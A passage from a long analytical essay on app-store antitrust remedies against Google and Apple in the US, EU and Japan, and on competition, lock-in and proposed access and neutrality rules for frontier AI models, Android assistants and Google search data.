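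The game Fortnite showed how much the extra steps mattered on Android. When its developer, Epic Games, released the phone version in 2018, it asked Android users to download it from Epic's website or Samsung's store. In *Epic Games, Inc. v. Google LLC*, McKeown (2025), writing for a federal appeals court, counted more than 15 steps for a direct download. Android showed the same warnings whether the download came from a trusted developer or an obvious fraud. Epic found that 35% of the people who started the process gave up after seeing the warnings. In 2020 Epic put the game in Google's Play Store, which by then handled 95% of Android app downloads in the United States. In 2021 the store's operating profit margin was 71%.

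### Why Google lost and Apple mostly won

Soon after Fortnite reached both Apple's and Google's app stores, Epic turned on hidden code that let players pay Epic directly, avoiding the stores' 30% fee. Apple and Google removed the game in August 2020, and Epic sued them both the same day.

Epic's case against Apple came first. In September 2021 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers rejected all of Epic's federal antitrust claims. She found that Apple had considerable power over mobile game transactions but faced competition from Google, and that people seemed to stay with their iPhones mainly because they liked them. She ruled against Apple only for stopping developers from telling users about other ways to pay, which violated California's unfair competition law.

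In December 2023 a jury unanimously found that Google had illegally monopolised Android app distribution and in-app billing. The jury had heard about several deals that protected the Play Store. Google's contracts put the store on the home screen of manufacturers' phones, and Google shared revenue with some manufacturers if they installed no other app store. It proposed paying Samsung to turn Samsung's store into a channel for the Play Store. When Epic stayed out of the Play Store in 2018, Google feared "contagion" and gave 22 leading game developers cash and other benefits in return for not launching on any other Android store.

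Google, whose platform was more open, received the tougher order. Its lawyers argued that the Apple ruling should have settled the matter, since it treated the two companies as competitors. McKeown answered that Apple doesn't license iOS to other phone makers and had no rival stores to make deals against. American antitrust law mostly punishes companies for what they do to competitors, and Apple had never allowed competing stores on the iPhone. Americans therefore got no right to use other stores there.

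### The 2024 order and the shared catalogue

In October 2024, Judge James Donato issued a three-year order against Google. It barred Google from paying manufacturers and developers to favour the Play Store and from requiring developers to use its payment system. It also required Google to carry rival app stores inside the Play Store and to let those stores offer the Play Store's catalogue of more than two million apps.

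The catalogue term addresses the indirect network effect, which works against a new store with few apps. If a user wants 20 particular apps and a new store has a random half of the apps people want, the chance that it has all 20 is 0.5²⁰, or less than one in a million. With 95% of the apps, the chance is still only 36%. Real catalogues are not random, and people can keep two stores on one phone, so the actual handicap is smaller. But a store that lacks a few popular apps is still a poor replacement for one that has everything.

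Google objected that the order did not match the offence, because nobody had found it liable for withholding its catalogue. McKeown replied that Google's illegal conduct had strengthened the network effects, and that a court may take away the benefits of a violation as well as forbid it. Microsoft's protocol licences had also gone beyond the proven conduct, but they were meant to protect a future rival, while Donato's order aimed to undo an advantage Google already had.

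According to Google's *Play developers’ app and game listings in the US*, a rival store that receives the Play catalogue gets the name, icon, description and pictures of each app. When a user picks one, Google Play handles the download on its usual terms and still collects its fee. The rival store can therefore show a full catalogue from its first day, but it cannot undercut Google on any of these apps. To compete on price, it must persuade developers to supply it directly, which they might do once the catalogue has brought in enough users.

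Developers can also withdraw their apps from the shared catalogue, which includes them by default. Most small developers will probably stay in, because people seldom change defaults. Large developers pay more attention, and the technology writer John Gruber, quoted in *Google and Epic Cancel Settlement, Third-Party App Stores* (Tsai, 2026), guessed that all the big ones would leave, with games a possible exception.

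### The settlement that Epic and Google withdrew

Google lost its appeal in July 2025, and that October the Supreme Court refused to pause the order. Since October 29, American developers have been free to offer other payment methods and to link to downloads elsewhere. A week later, Epic and Google asked Donato to soften the rest of the order.

*The Economics of Remedies to Restore Competition in Epic v. Google* (Khoury, 2026) describes Epic and Google's proposal, under which Google could have kept rival stores out of the Play Store and denied them access to its catalogue. In exchange, Google would have capped its commissions, though it could have charged them even when developers used another payment system. It also emerged that Epic had agreed to pay Google $800 million over six years for joint marketing and work on Unreal Engine, Epic's software for building games. Donato remarked that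 two "mortal enemies" were "suddenly BFFs". The Federal Trade Commission warned that private parties might trade away the public's interest in the order. Epic's economist, Douglas Bernheim, defended the new terms as a better way to achieve lasting competition.

Donato appointed his own economist, Nancy Rose of MIT, to advise him. In a July 2026 declaration, she wrote that the settlement was unlikely to let potential competitors overcome their "long-standing network-effect disadvantage in a timely manner" (quoted by Tsai). A capped fee makes it cheaper to sell apps through Google, and simpler sideloading makes a rival store easier to install, but neither brings apps to that store. According to MLex's *Epic, Google settlement changes not backed 'by evidence,' US judge's expert says* (2026), Rose also found that three sets of changes appeared to lack the evidence the court had asked for.

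Days later the companies withdrew the proposal. Google said it wanted to avoid prolonging the uncertainty (Siddiqui 2026, *Android’s biggest store-within-a-store shakeup starts next week*).

Rose's emphasis on time matters because the order expires around November 1, 2027, according to RevenueCat, which sells subscription software to app developers. Google began to carry rival stores and share its catalogue on July 22, 2026, so the two most ambitious parts of the three-year remedy will run for about fifteen months unless the court extends them. A network effect that built up over more than a decade may well outlast them.

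### Rival stores inside Google Play

Aptoide Games was the first store to arrive, from a Portuguese company that has run an independent Android store for years. It was hard to find at first. Google had said that users would need a direct link or particular search phrases, and Epic complained that Google wanted to move rival stores to a separate page, according to Law360's *Epic Says Google Wants To Hide Rival App Stores In Search*.

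At a hearing on August 13, Epic's lawyer searched Google Play for "store for apps". The results listed physical shops, and Donato asked why Walmart had come up. He told Google to show rival stores for every variation of the search that was "even only 70 percent properly phrased" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Judge orders Google to make rival app stores easy to install*). To install a rival store, users also had to press "View" before they saw "Install", a step that ordinary apps did not require. Donato called such steps "anti-competitive friction" and gave Google a week to remove them.

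The order worked, at least for installation. Grush (2026) tried Aptoide Games that autumn for *I downloaded the first third-party app store from Google Play*, found it through the search bar and had it running in under a minute. The store offered nearly every game he could think of, mostly from Google's catalogue, and he thought it "a bit redundant" next to Google Play. In early November, Aptoide Games was still the only rival store on Google Play.

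Google's conditions may be one reason. A store must pay $5,000 a year for the catalogue, according to Siddiqui, and Grush gives a $15,000 annual fee for a place in the Play Store, with further charges if reviews cost more than $10,000 a month. Google must approve each new app, and it can audit a sample of the store's catalogue, in which no more than 2% of apps may break the content rules. Donato's order allows a "reasonable fee" for security checks. Google wanted the order to require only that it charge every store the same, but McKeown noted that Google could then keep them all out with one unreasonably high price. Google's fees are small for Amazon or Samsung, but they are an obstacle for volunteers who run a free store with no income.

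Outside the United States, Google does not have to put rival stores in the Play Store. It planned instead to let stores register for one-tap installation from December 1, 2026, for an annual fee (McNeal, 2026, *Android opens enrollment for program that brings one-tap sideloading for app stores*). Stores that do not register keep the old installation process.

Sideloading an Android app from an unverified developer is about to get harder. Simons (2026), in *Android’s controversial sideloading rules go global in January*, lists the steps: the user must open a hidden settings menu, switch on an option, confirm that nobody is pressuring them, restart the phone, wait 24 hours and then return to the menu. Google says this protects people from scammers, and that registered developers account for over 99% of Android installations. The campaign Keep Android Open objects that developers must now identify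 themselves to Google, pay it and accept its terms even if they never use its store. Registration therefore gives Google some control over apps distributed entirely by its competitors.

### Apple and outside payments in the United States

The American court order against Apple covered only what developers could tell users about other ways to pay. It took effect in January 2024, after the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Apple then allowed links to outside websites but claimed a 27% commission on purchases there, or 12% for small developers. It also limited how the links could look and showed a full-screen warning to anyone who tapped one.

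On a $10 purchase, a developer using Apple's payment system kept $7.00. If the user paid on the web, Apple took 27%, or $2.70, and the card processor took perhaps another 30 cents, so the developer still kept $7.00. The developer also lost the customers who abandoned the purchase at the warning. By May 2024, 34 of roughly 136,000 developers had applied to use the links. Apple had charged the same 27% two years earlier, when the Dutch competition authority made it allow other payment systems in dating apps.

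Gonzalez Rogers ruled on April 30, 2025, that Apple had wilfully disobeyed her order. She barred it from charging any commission on purchases outside the app and from using the warning to discourage them. Spotify and Amazon's Kindle soon added links to their American apps, and Fortnite returned to American iPhones within weeks. In December 2025 the appeals court upheld the contempt finding but thought a permanent ban on commissions went too far, and sent the question of a fair fee back to her.

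This leaves a gap in any order that opens a route without setting its price. Google, too, has told American developers that it will charge for outside purchases and for downloads that follow a link from a Play Store app. It first set a start date of October 1, 2026, then moved it to December 1. A year earlier, Epic's chief executive, Tim Sweeney, had celebrated that outside payments were coming "without fees, scare screens and friction" (quoted in Engadget's *Supreme Court denies Google's request to pause Play Store changes*).

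### Europe's rules for stores and device functions

The European Union's Digital Markets Act applies without an antitrust finding. Since March 2024, it has required Apple to allow other app stores on iPhones. It also requires Apple to give outside firms free access to the same operating system functions that Apple's own products use.

Apple let European developers keep the old terms or accept new ones that allowed them to use other stores. The new terms had lower commissions but added a €0.50 fee for each user's first installation in a year, beyond the first million. A large company whose free game drew three million European users would owe €1 million a year (two million × €0.50), however little the game earned. A developer with a popular free app therefore took a serious risk by accepting the new terms, even if it mainly wanted to try another store.

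The installation process also discouraged users. Epic opened its own store on European iPhones in August 2024 and reported that about 65% of the people who began to install it gave up. Epic said the figure fell to about 25% after Apple shortened the process in 2025, though the store and its games were the same. These numbers come from Epic, which was campaigning against Apple, but they are in line with the 35% who had abandoned Fortnite on Android.

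In April 2025 the European Commission fined Apple €500 million for restricting what developers could tell users about offers elsewhere. Apple appealed and said it would replace its per-installation charge with a 5% commission. The Commission has had to argue with Apple over fees and wording, much as it did with Microsoft after 2004, although this time it had a law written for the purpose.

In March 2025 the Commission also specified nine iPhone features that Apple must open to other companies' devices, including notifications on watches, quick pairing of headphones and wireless file transfer. Apple challenged this decision in court too. It argued that the rule forced it to give its inventions away to competitors and to build for other firms' products before it could release its own features.

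### Japan's smartphone law

Japan's law on competition in smartphone software took full effect on December 18, 2025. Like the European act, it requires Apple and Google to allow other stores and payment systems, and it limits their ability to reserve operating system functions for themselves. But the Japanese law lets them justify restrictions that protect security, privacy or young users, and it does not require Apple to allow downloads directly from websites.

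Apple opened Japanese iPhones to other stores on time, and again charged fees. It set a 5% commission on sales in apps from other stores, and up to 15% on web purchases users make after following a link from an App Store app. Sweeney said these terms would keep Fortnite off Japanese iPhones.

| Place and company | What the rule opened | What the company attached |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Google | Rival stores inside Google Play, with its catalogue | Annual fees, audits, and Google's usual fee on catalogue apps |
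| United States, Apple | Links to outside payment | 27% commission and a full-screen warning, until the court barred them in 2025 |
| European Union, Apple | Rival stores; free access to device functions | €0.50 per yearly installation beyond a million; a long installation process |
| Japan, Apple | Rival stores and outside payment | 5% on sales in other stores' apps; up to 15% on linked web purchases |

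### What has changed for users and developers

The clearest change is in fees. In March 2026 Google announced that it would cut its standard 30% commission to 20%, and to 15% on some new installations, according to Engadget's *Google ends its 30 percent app store fee*. At 20%, a developer keeps $8 of a $10 purchase instead of $7, or 14% more. Donato's order did not set a commission. The cut came out of Google's negotiations with Epic, and Google made it without waiting for court approval. IBM and Microsoft also changed their terms to end legal trouble. Google would probably have made some cut anyway, because it had already lowered the fee to 15% in limited cases seven months after Epic sued.

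Lower fees have not clearly meant lower prices. In 2025 the consultancy Analysis Group studied European developers who had moved to Apple's cheaper terms and found that they kept or raised their prices on about nine products in ten. Apple paid for the study, which covered only a few months. The result is still what simple economics predicts. A developer that sells p-dollar items to D(p) customers, pays the store a share f and spends c to supply each item earns

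((1 − f)p − c) × D(p)

Many digital goods cost almost nothing to supply. When the supply cost is zero, the developer keeps the same share of revenue at any price, so the most profitable price is the same whether the store takes 30% or 15%. If each item costs $2 to supply and demand falls in a straight line to zero at $20, cutting the fee from 30% to 20% lowers the most profitable price only from $11.43 to $11.25. Most of the gain goes to the developer. Any further benefit to users would come later, if higher margins lead to more or better apps.

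Allowing payment outside the app store gives developers a reason to offer discounts to users who pay on the web. Proton, a Swiss maker of privacy software, announced discounts of up to 30% for American users after the 2025 ruling against Apple. Proton is only one example, and many other developers may have kept what they saved on commission.

Use of the alternative stores is harder to judge because the stores publish few figures and choose which ones to publish. Epic said in August 2024 that it hoped for 100 million installations of its mobile store by the end of the year, and later reported 29 million, counting Android worldwide as well as European iPhones. Setapp, one of the first alternative stores on European iPhones, announced in early 2026 that it would close and blamed Apple's complicated and changing terms. TechSpot's *Google cuts Play Store fee to 20%* reports that Epic planned to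 return Fortnite to the Play Store worldwide after the cut. If even the largest challenger prefers Google's store at a lower fee, the threat of rival stores may have more effect than the stores themselves.

### Effects on investment and new features

Opponents of the American order expected it to reduce innovation. *Amicus Brief to the US District Court* (2024), from the Washington think tank ITIF, argued that giving rivals the Play catalogue would deprive consumers of competition in innovation. If every store can offer the same apps, none has much reason to find or finance its own. Hovenkamp made a similar prediction about compulsory sharing, and Aptoide Games, the store Grush called "redundant", looks rather like the result Hovenkamp feared. But it also has a few exclusive apps, some with special rewards, and one store in its first months cannot show what others would do with a full catalogue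 and more time.

The argument about investment is weaker than it sounds for the Play Store itself. At a 71% operating margin, the store spends about $29 of every $100 it collects, so it could lose a third of its revenue and still make money. Google might still spend less on Android, which it gives away and pays for partly through the store. Neither side has measured whether it has done so, and a cut would be hard to tell apart from other changes while Google is spending so heavily on AI.

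Europe provides better evidence about the release of features. In June 2024 Apple said that it would hold back several features there because of the Digital Markets Act, including its set of AI tools, called Apple Intelligence, and a feature that shows an iPhone's screen on a Mac. American iPhones got Apple Intelligence that October, and European iPhones got it the following spring. Macs fall outside these rules, and European Macs had the tools from October if the user set the language to American English, so the law, or Apple's reaction to it, probably caused the delay on iPhones. Live translation through AirPods reached Europe about three months late, in December 2025. The screen feature had still not arrived at the end of that year, more than a year after its release elsewhere.

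European users therefore did lose something. It is less certain how much of the delay was engineering and how much was strategy, since Apple was campaigning for the act's repeal and every missing feature gave it an argument. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition chief, took the 2024 announcement as an admission that the features would shut out competitors. Counting only Apple's delays of a few months also leaves out the benefits of opening the iPhone. A watchmaker that can now show iPhone messages has a reason to improve its watch, and its customers gain a feature.

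Competition seems to have brought at least one kind of app to iPhones everywhere. For years Apple had kept emulators, programs that run old console games, out of its store. In April 2024 it began to allow them worldwide, just as AltStore, an app store from the developer of the emulator Delta, was preparing to open in Europe. Delta went into Apple's store outside the EU and quickly became one of its most popular free apps. Apple did not credit the European law, but the timing is hard to explain without it.

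## Lock-in around frontier AI and the remedies available

Frontier AI developers run their own applications, such as ChatGPT and Claude, and charge other companies to send requests to the same models from their programs. A model is therefore a platform, and its developer often competes with the firms that build on it.

In July 2024 the European Commission, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission published a joint statement on competition in AI. The agencies worried that a few firms might control scarce inputs such as chips, that companies already dominant in digital markets might extend their power into AI, and that partnerships between big platforms and AI developers might make both problems worse. They recommended fair dealing, interoperability and choice, but the statement was not binding. Two years later the Commission ordered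 Google to open parts of Android to rival AI assistants and to share its search data.

### Clouds and chips

Frontier AI developers need enormous computing power and rent much of it from Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Nvidia supplies most of the chips, along with programming tools that most AI engineers know, so switching to another maker's chips means rewriting and retuning the code that runs the model.

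The biggest developers can do this work. OpenAI agreed in 2019 to use Microsoft's Azure as its only cloud, and regulators' concern about AI partnerships has centred on that deal. Barnett (2026) shows in *A "Minority Report" on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem* how quickly the exclusivity disappeared. In January 2025 Microsoft reduced it to a right of first refusal, and in October it gave that up too. By then OpenAI had signed contracts with Oracle, CoreWeave and Google. Anthropic runs its models on chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon.

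Ordinary cloud customers seem more stuck. The British authority found in July 2025 that fewer than 1% of them changed provider in a year, although satisfied customers stay too. A company that keeps all its records in one cloud has a reason to use the models sold there. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026), a proposal from Vanderbilt University's policy accelerator, describes GPT-5 as natively available only through Azure, and Claude only through Amazon and Google. The claim about Claude was already out of date, because Microsoft had begun selling it in November 2025.

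A Federal Trade Commission investigation found that a large cloud company had given its own AI partner priority over a startup when it allocated scarce chips. The EU's Data Act, a portability law, only makes switching providers easier and cheaper. It has required cloud companies to help departing customers since September 2025, and from January 2027 it bans charging them for the move.

### Models behind an interface

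A program that uses a model sends it text and gets text back, and the program's owner pays by the amount of text. Many suppliers have copied OpenAI's format for these requests, so a programmer can often switch a program to a different model by changing a few lines of code.

Getting the same results from the new model is harder. In a hypothetical example, a company's agent handles insurance claims in 20 steps. After the company spends months adjusting the instructions, each step succeeds 99% of the time, so the whole task succeeds 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). A new model may be better in general, but if each step succeeds only 97% of the time with instructions written for the old model, the whole task succeeds 54% of the time. The company has to rewrite and retest the instructions before it benefits from the new model.

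Developers also retire old models, so customers have to do some of this retesting even if they stay. The effective switching cost is therefore lower than the full cost of the work.

Ramzanali and Rajan cite estimates from Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, that OpenAI's share of business spending on model access fell from about half in late 2023 to 27% in 2025, when Anthropic's share was 40%. Even if these estimates are right, customers may not have switched. If total spending tripled, a supplier whose share fell from 50% to 27% would still sell 62% more than before, and new customers could account for the whole change in shares.

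A business can also depend on a model even when its own investment doesn't lock it in. The startup Windsurf made a coding tool whose users relied heavily on Claude. In May 2025 the press reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf. Less than a month later, Anthropic gave Windsurf under five days' notice before ending its direct access to some Claude models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said at a conference that "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Some of Windsurf's users left for competing tools.

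Anthropic also sells its own coding tool, Claude Code. It had an ordinary commercial reason not to supply its main rival, but a spokesperson said it was saving capacity for lasting partners, so its motive is hard to determine. OpenAI's purchase of Windsurf fell through, Google hired Windsurf's chief executive, and another startup bought the rest of the company. Windsurf now offers more than 20 models from at least six developers, which gives it some protection if it loses access to any one of them.

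### Tools, agents and stored memory

Agents need access to other software, such as a company's calendar or customer database. In November 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for these connections, and OpenAI and Google adopted it the next year. A company that builds a connector to its database for one model can now use it with others. European regulators spent years forcing Microsoft to disclose this kind of interface, but the AI developers shared theirs voluntarily, probably because none of them was dominant enough to gain from keeping it closed.

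Pricing can still tie a customer to one developer's tools. In January 2026 Anthropic blocked outside coding tools that had been running on its flat-rate subscriptions. A programmer might pay $100 a month for a subscription and use it for work that would cost $400 at the metered price. If the subscription works only in the developer's own tool, doing the same work through an independent tool would cost at least $400.

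Memory may become a stronger source of lock-in for individuals. Since April 2025 ChatGPT has been able to draw on all of a user's past conversations, so it becomes more useful the longer someone stays. Users can download their conversations, and another assistant can read them, because language models handle plain prose well. Moving memory between assistants is therefore technically easier than moving ten years of accounts between bookkeeping programs.

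Companies have more to lose, because a firm that has adapted a closed model to its work can take its training examples to a competitor but not the adapted model itself. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, avoid this problem, and Ramzanali and Rajan cite evidence that the gap between them and closed models has narrowed. However, some of their licences restrict large users.

### Phones and office software

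Google and Microsoft can put their assistants in front of people who never looked for one, but so far this has won them a smaller share of use than one might expect. Barnett cites StatCounter's figures for American chatbot use in December 2025, when ChatGPT had 75%, Microsoft's Copilot 9.4%, the startup Perplexity 7.4% and Google's Gemini almost 6%. Microsoft had built Copilot into Office, but OpenAI, whose models power Copilot, was reportedly charging businesses less than Microsoft did.

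These figures are a poor guide to assistant use on phones, however, because StatCounter counts the visits that chatbots send to websites. It misses tasks such as booking a taxi or replying to a message, which an assistant can do without sending the user to a website.

Fiona Scott Morton, an economist at the Brussels think tank Bruegel, argues in *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe* (2026) that phones are where the market could tip. Most people carry one phone, so an assistant that works badly on it has no other good way to reach them. She compares Gemini's privileges on Android with the contracts that protected Google's search engine. She also wants regulators to look at the deal Apple and Google announced in January 2026, under which Apple is basing its next AI models on Gemini. Apple reportedly pays Google about $1 billion a year for this, but Google pays Apple more than $20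 billion a year under their search agreement, so the smaller payment alone doesn't show which company is in effect paying the other.

### What earlier remedies would look like

| Earlier remedy | Counterpart for AI | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|
| IBM's separate prices | Selling models apart from applications, cloud services and office software | Much of what an AI application does happens inside the model, so there may be little left to price |
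| Microsoft's protocol disclosure | Documented, stable interfaces for models and agents | A document can describe how to ask a question but not what the model will answer |
| AT&T's duty to connect | Equal treatment of everyone who builds on a model | Customers can't easily tell when they are getting worse service |
| Keeping a phone number | Taking conversations, memory and company data elsewhere | Adapted models stay behind |
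| Choice screens | A choice of assistant on phones and computers | A rival that can't use the phone's functions is a poor choice |
| Opening iPhone functions to other firms' watches | Opening phone functions to rival assistants | An assistant needs much wider permissions than a watch |

The Microsoft comparison fails because a model has no fixed rules to document, a problem that also affects several of the other comparisons. Microsoft's protocols did follow fixed rules, so engineers could check the documentation by writing a program from it. A model's developer cannot predict every answer, and the same request may produce different answers on different days. A regulator could require developers to announce changes, keep old versions available for a fixed time and publish test results. These measures would make a model's behaviour easier to plan around, but another firm could not use them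 to build a substitute.

### A neutrality rule

Ramzanali and Rajan propose a law for developers that sell access to their models, based on the rules that once governed telephone companies and on Tim Wu's 2003 idea of "net neutrality" for broadband. Their draft bans "unjust or unreasonable discrimination" between "similarly situated" customers in price, speed, usage limits, reliability or access to model versions. The developer's own applications and the companies it has invested in count as customers. OpenAI, for example, could favour the legal software firm Harvey, which its startup fund has invested in, over other legal startups.

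The draft would also bar developers from charging customers for switching or for using several models, favouring affiliates when computing power is short, or using confidential information from a customer's application to compete with it. Developers would have to publish their prices and their policies on refusing service. They could still sell different tiers of service at different prices.

Ramzanali and Rajan say the rule would have stopped Anthropic from cutting off Windsurf. Anthropic would surely have argued that a company OpenAI was about to buy was not "similarly situated" to its other customers, and a court would have had to decide whether it was.

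The ban on bundles may be broader than intended. It covers any package that combines model access with a product the model doesn't need, which on a plain reading includes Copilot in Office. Another clause seems to contain a drafting error. It lists cases in which the law would not require a developer to act, apparently so that developers could refuse service to protect against fraud and attacks. As written, it only excuses them from providing that protection. Anyone adopting the text would need to fix this, given the harm a model can do when misused.

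A neutrality rule is also hard to enforce, because a developer could quietly give some customers a slightly weaker model. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from p to q, at the usual 5% level of statistical significance, a customer needs roughly this many test tasks before the change and the same number after it:

n = 7.84 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ (p − q)²

Detecting a fall from 80% to 77% takes about 2,900 tasks each time. A large company could afford this, but a startup might not. A developer might also train its model mostly with its own coding tool, so that the model works best with that tool. The developer's tool would then have an advantage even though every customer got the same model at the same price.

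The draft would apply to every company that offers a model, including newcomers. Hovenkamp's main condition for compulsory sharing was that the product be dominant, and no single developer clearly dominates the sale of model access. Refusing to supply a giant rival may be reasonable self-defence for a small developer.

### The functions Android must open

The European Commission's orders of July 16, 2026 are narrower. They rest on Google's existing position and specify what the Digital Markets Act already requires of it. About 60% of mobile users in the EU have Android devices, according to the Commission's press release on the orders, *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). Android users can install ChatGPT or Claude as an ordinary app, but only Google's assistant gets full use of the phone. The Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*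 page on Android lists eleven functions that Google must open.

| Function | What a rival assistant gains | Can Google require certification? |
|---|---|---|
| Home button or navigation bar | The user can hold it to open the assistant, which then sees the screen | No |
| Wake word | It responds to a spoken phrase, even when the screen is off | No |
| App data stored on the phone | It can search data that apps and the user have agreed to share | Yes |
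| Context-aware suggestions | It can offer help unasked, such as a flight number during a call | Yes |
| Live sensor data | It can use the microphone, camera, screen and speakers continuously | No |
| Actions in apps | It can do tasks that apps offer, such as sending a message, including in Gmail, Calendar and Maps | Yes |
| Screen automation | It can operate an app in a separate window while the user does something else | Yes |
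| System settings | It can change brightness, Bluetooth and so on | Yes |
| Google's models on the phone | It can call them and get the same performance as Google's services | No |
| Its own models on the phone | It can install and run them on the same terms as Google's | No |
| Background work | It can keep working while the user is in another app | No |

Google must open these functions in Android 18, by August 1, 2027 at the latest. It has until Android 19, and August 1, 2028 at the latest, to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at once. Access must be free, as effective as Google's own, and available on other manufacturers' Android phones. Google can't add unnecessary steps or reserve functions for the default assistant. When it adds something new to one of the eleven functions, rivals must get it at the same time, which is close to what ADAPSO asked of IBM in 1973.

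For the five functions marked "Yes", Google may admit only assistants that meet published standards for privacy, security and integrity. It must publish draft terms by February 1, 2027 and final terms by May 1, and decide each application within four weeks. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal commentary, notes that the Commission's April draft had no such certification scheme and set most deadlines for early 2027. The five functions include most of what makes an assistant useful, and Google, or an authority it approves, will judge Google's competitors on criteria such as whether they are "adequately hardened against key agentic risks". In an earlier order about the iPhone, the Commission refused to leave such judgments to Apple.

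The commentary's complaint is fair, but the risks are different. A faulty watch may miss a notification, whereas a hijacked assistant could read someone's email and send money. Oddly, the five do not include live access to the microphone and camera, so the main protection there is the user's consent.

The order also lets manufacturers preinstall apps and sell the default position, the practice that probably weakened the 2018 Android decision. Rival assistants will work properly for people who choose them, but the order does nothing to make people consider them.

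Apple faces a similar duty on the iPhone. In June 2026 it said it would delay its new AI version of Siri in the EU because of the Digital Markets Act. Scott Morton expects Apple to give way eventually because it won't want to lose European buyers to Android.

### Who may receive Google's search data

The second order covers what people search for, what Google shows them and what they click on. AI chatbots need this data too, because many of them search the web before answering. The Digital Markets Act already obliged Google to share it. But according to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* page on search, Google's version removed 90% to 100% of unique queries and excluded chatbots, and hardly anyone wanted it.

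Chatbots that search the web now qualify. An applicant must have offered a search service in the EU for at least two years, or be less than two years old with more than €50 million in investment. It must also have averaged at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU over the past year. It must not be under EU sanctions or controlled by a country that poses a serious security risk. An independent auditor checks each applicant before it gets any data, again within six months, and then every year.

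Recipients may use the data only to improve search. They can't train general-purpose AI models on it, use it for advertising or simply copy Google's results. Each can have access for up to five years, and the data must be at least a week old. The limits are meant to push recipients to build their own technology.

Google must first remove names, addresses and exact times, and drop long queries and those with rare terms. Each remaining user must be in a group of at least 1,000 people with the same location, device type and language, and 95% of users will be in groups of 29,000 or more. These steps protect the person searching, but a query about a footballer can still contain the footballer's name.

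Google may charge for the extra cost of sharing and a reasonable return on the capital involved. The one-off cost of setting up the system is divided by the number of companies that have qualified or started an audit within six months of the order. If that cost is €6 million and there are ten such companies, each pays €600,000, and so does any company that joins later. Google may add a margin in exceptional cases, such as when the recipient is also a very large company, but never for small and medium-sized firms.

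Google must start sharing search data in January 2027. The data may help less than the Commission hopes, because Google's greatest advantage is in unusual searches, which smaller engines rarely see and which are the most likely to identify someone.

### Google's objections

Google replied to both orders in *The DMA should not undercut security & privacy for Europeans*. It argues that assistants already have safe access to Android because phone makers vet them, and that the Android order would give outside apps powerful permissions without that check. On search, it objects that unfamiliar companies would receive Europeans' private queries without proper anonymisation or the users' knowledge. It also raises concerns about trade secrets and national security.

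The certification scheme answers part of the first objection, but the second is harder to dismiss. During the consultation on the draft, a Google researcher told Reuters that the company's security testers had identified users in the data in under two hours. Google has an obvious interest in finding such flaws, but TechRadar reported that Lukasz Olejnik, an independent security researcher, had similar concerns. The Commission says that it and Google tested the measures over several rounds, and it can tighten them if independent tests find weaknesses. Teresa Ribera, its competition chief, said that consumers could be "absolutely reassured" (Hirst, 2026, *Consumers need not fear Google's DMA privacy claims, EU's Ribera says*). That is too strong, because the scheme relies partly on contracts and an audit cannot recall leaked data.

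In late September, Google asked the EU's General Court to suspend the search-data order while the case continues, according to The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026).

### Whether to act before a market settles

Barnett opposes early antitrust action in AI. He argues that partnerships with large platforms helped new developers enter, because few other investors would have funded such costly and risky work. Even DeepSeek, the Chinese developer known for a cheap model, may have spent around $500 million in total. He says critics compare these deals with an ideal market rather than a realistic alternative, in which OpenAI might have remained a little-known startup. He also notes that market leaders such as Nokia and BlackBerry fell quickly.

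Abbott and Marar (2025), in *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?*, a paper from the free-market Mercatus Center, make a similar case about data. Developers can buy it, license it, collect it from the web or generate it artificially. OpenAI's GPT-4 had a large lead in September 2023, but by November 2024 sixteen laboratories had produced better models. Abbott and Marar think existing antitrust law can deal with any abuses, and that forced sharing would discourage firms from building the platforms that produce the data.

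This is strong evidence about making models. It matters less for phones, where a newcomer needs Google's permission however good its model is. A newcomer also cannot buy Google's click records on the open market or collect them from the web. Barnett uses StatCounter's 75% share for ChatGPT to show that incumbents are losing, but that share would be worrying if users found it hard to leave.

Scott Morton replies that waiting has already failed once. American and European authorities spent more than a decade on Google's conduct in search and, in her view, achieved little. The AI market may tip faster, because a company with many users can learn from their requests and improve its product faster than its rivals. Ramzanali and Rajan add that even a short-lived leader can do harm, since a startup that loses access for a few months may not survive until the next leader arrives.

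Scott Morton also expects the Android order to bring AI investment to Europe. This is less convincing, because an assistant built in San Francisco gets the same access to European phones as one built in Paris.

The older cases support both sides. The American remedy against Microsoft came too late for Netscape and Java, but few companies took the protocol licences, which were meant to help the next challenger. The Commission had to guess less about Android, because rival assistants already exist and people use them. A neutrality law for every model developer would depend more on a forecast, since it assumes that access to a few companies' models will remain essential, although customers can still choose among several.

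## Whether opening access weakens safeguards

Google's main objection to the European orders on Android and search data was that they would make people less safe. Microsoft said much the same in 2002, when several American states wanted it to disclose more about Windows. The argument has three premises:

1. The safeguards that protect users sit at points the company controls, such as the review an app passes before it enters a store, or the servers that run an AI model.
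2. A remedy lets other firms go around those points.
3. Nobody supplies equally good protection anywhere else.

If all three hold, opening access makes people less safe.

The first premise is truer of AI than of phones. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) notes that an AI company can use its terms of service to decide what research a customer may do, what content is acceptable and when to suspend an account. Marciniak calls this "private governance" and worries that customers often cannot appeal, but the same power lets the company cut off a fraudster. On phones, the operating system enforces many safeguards, whichever store supplied the app. Android and iOS confine each app to its own storage and ask the user for permission before the app can turn on the microphone.

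Whether the second premise holds depends on the remedy. When a rival store inside Google Play offers an app from Google's catalogue, Google still delivers the download, so the app has passed Google's review. Someone who downloads an app from a website skips that review.

Epic's experience with Fortnite is relevant to the third. In August 2018, soon after Epic began distributing the game itself to avoid Google's store, a Google engineer found that another app on a Samsung phone could replace the file Epic's installer had downloaded with a malicious one. Google's store would not have had this flaw, so protection did fall for a while. Epic fixed the flaw within about two days and complained that Google had published the details too soon.

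### The security exception in the Microsoft judgments

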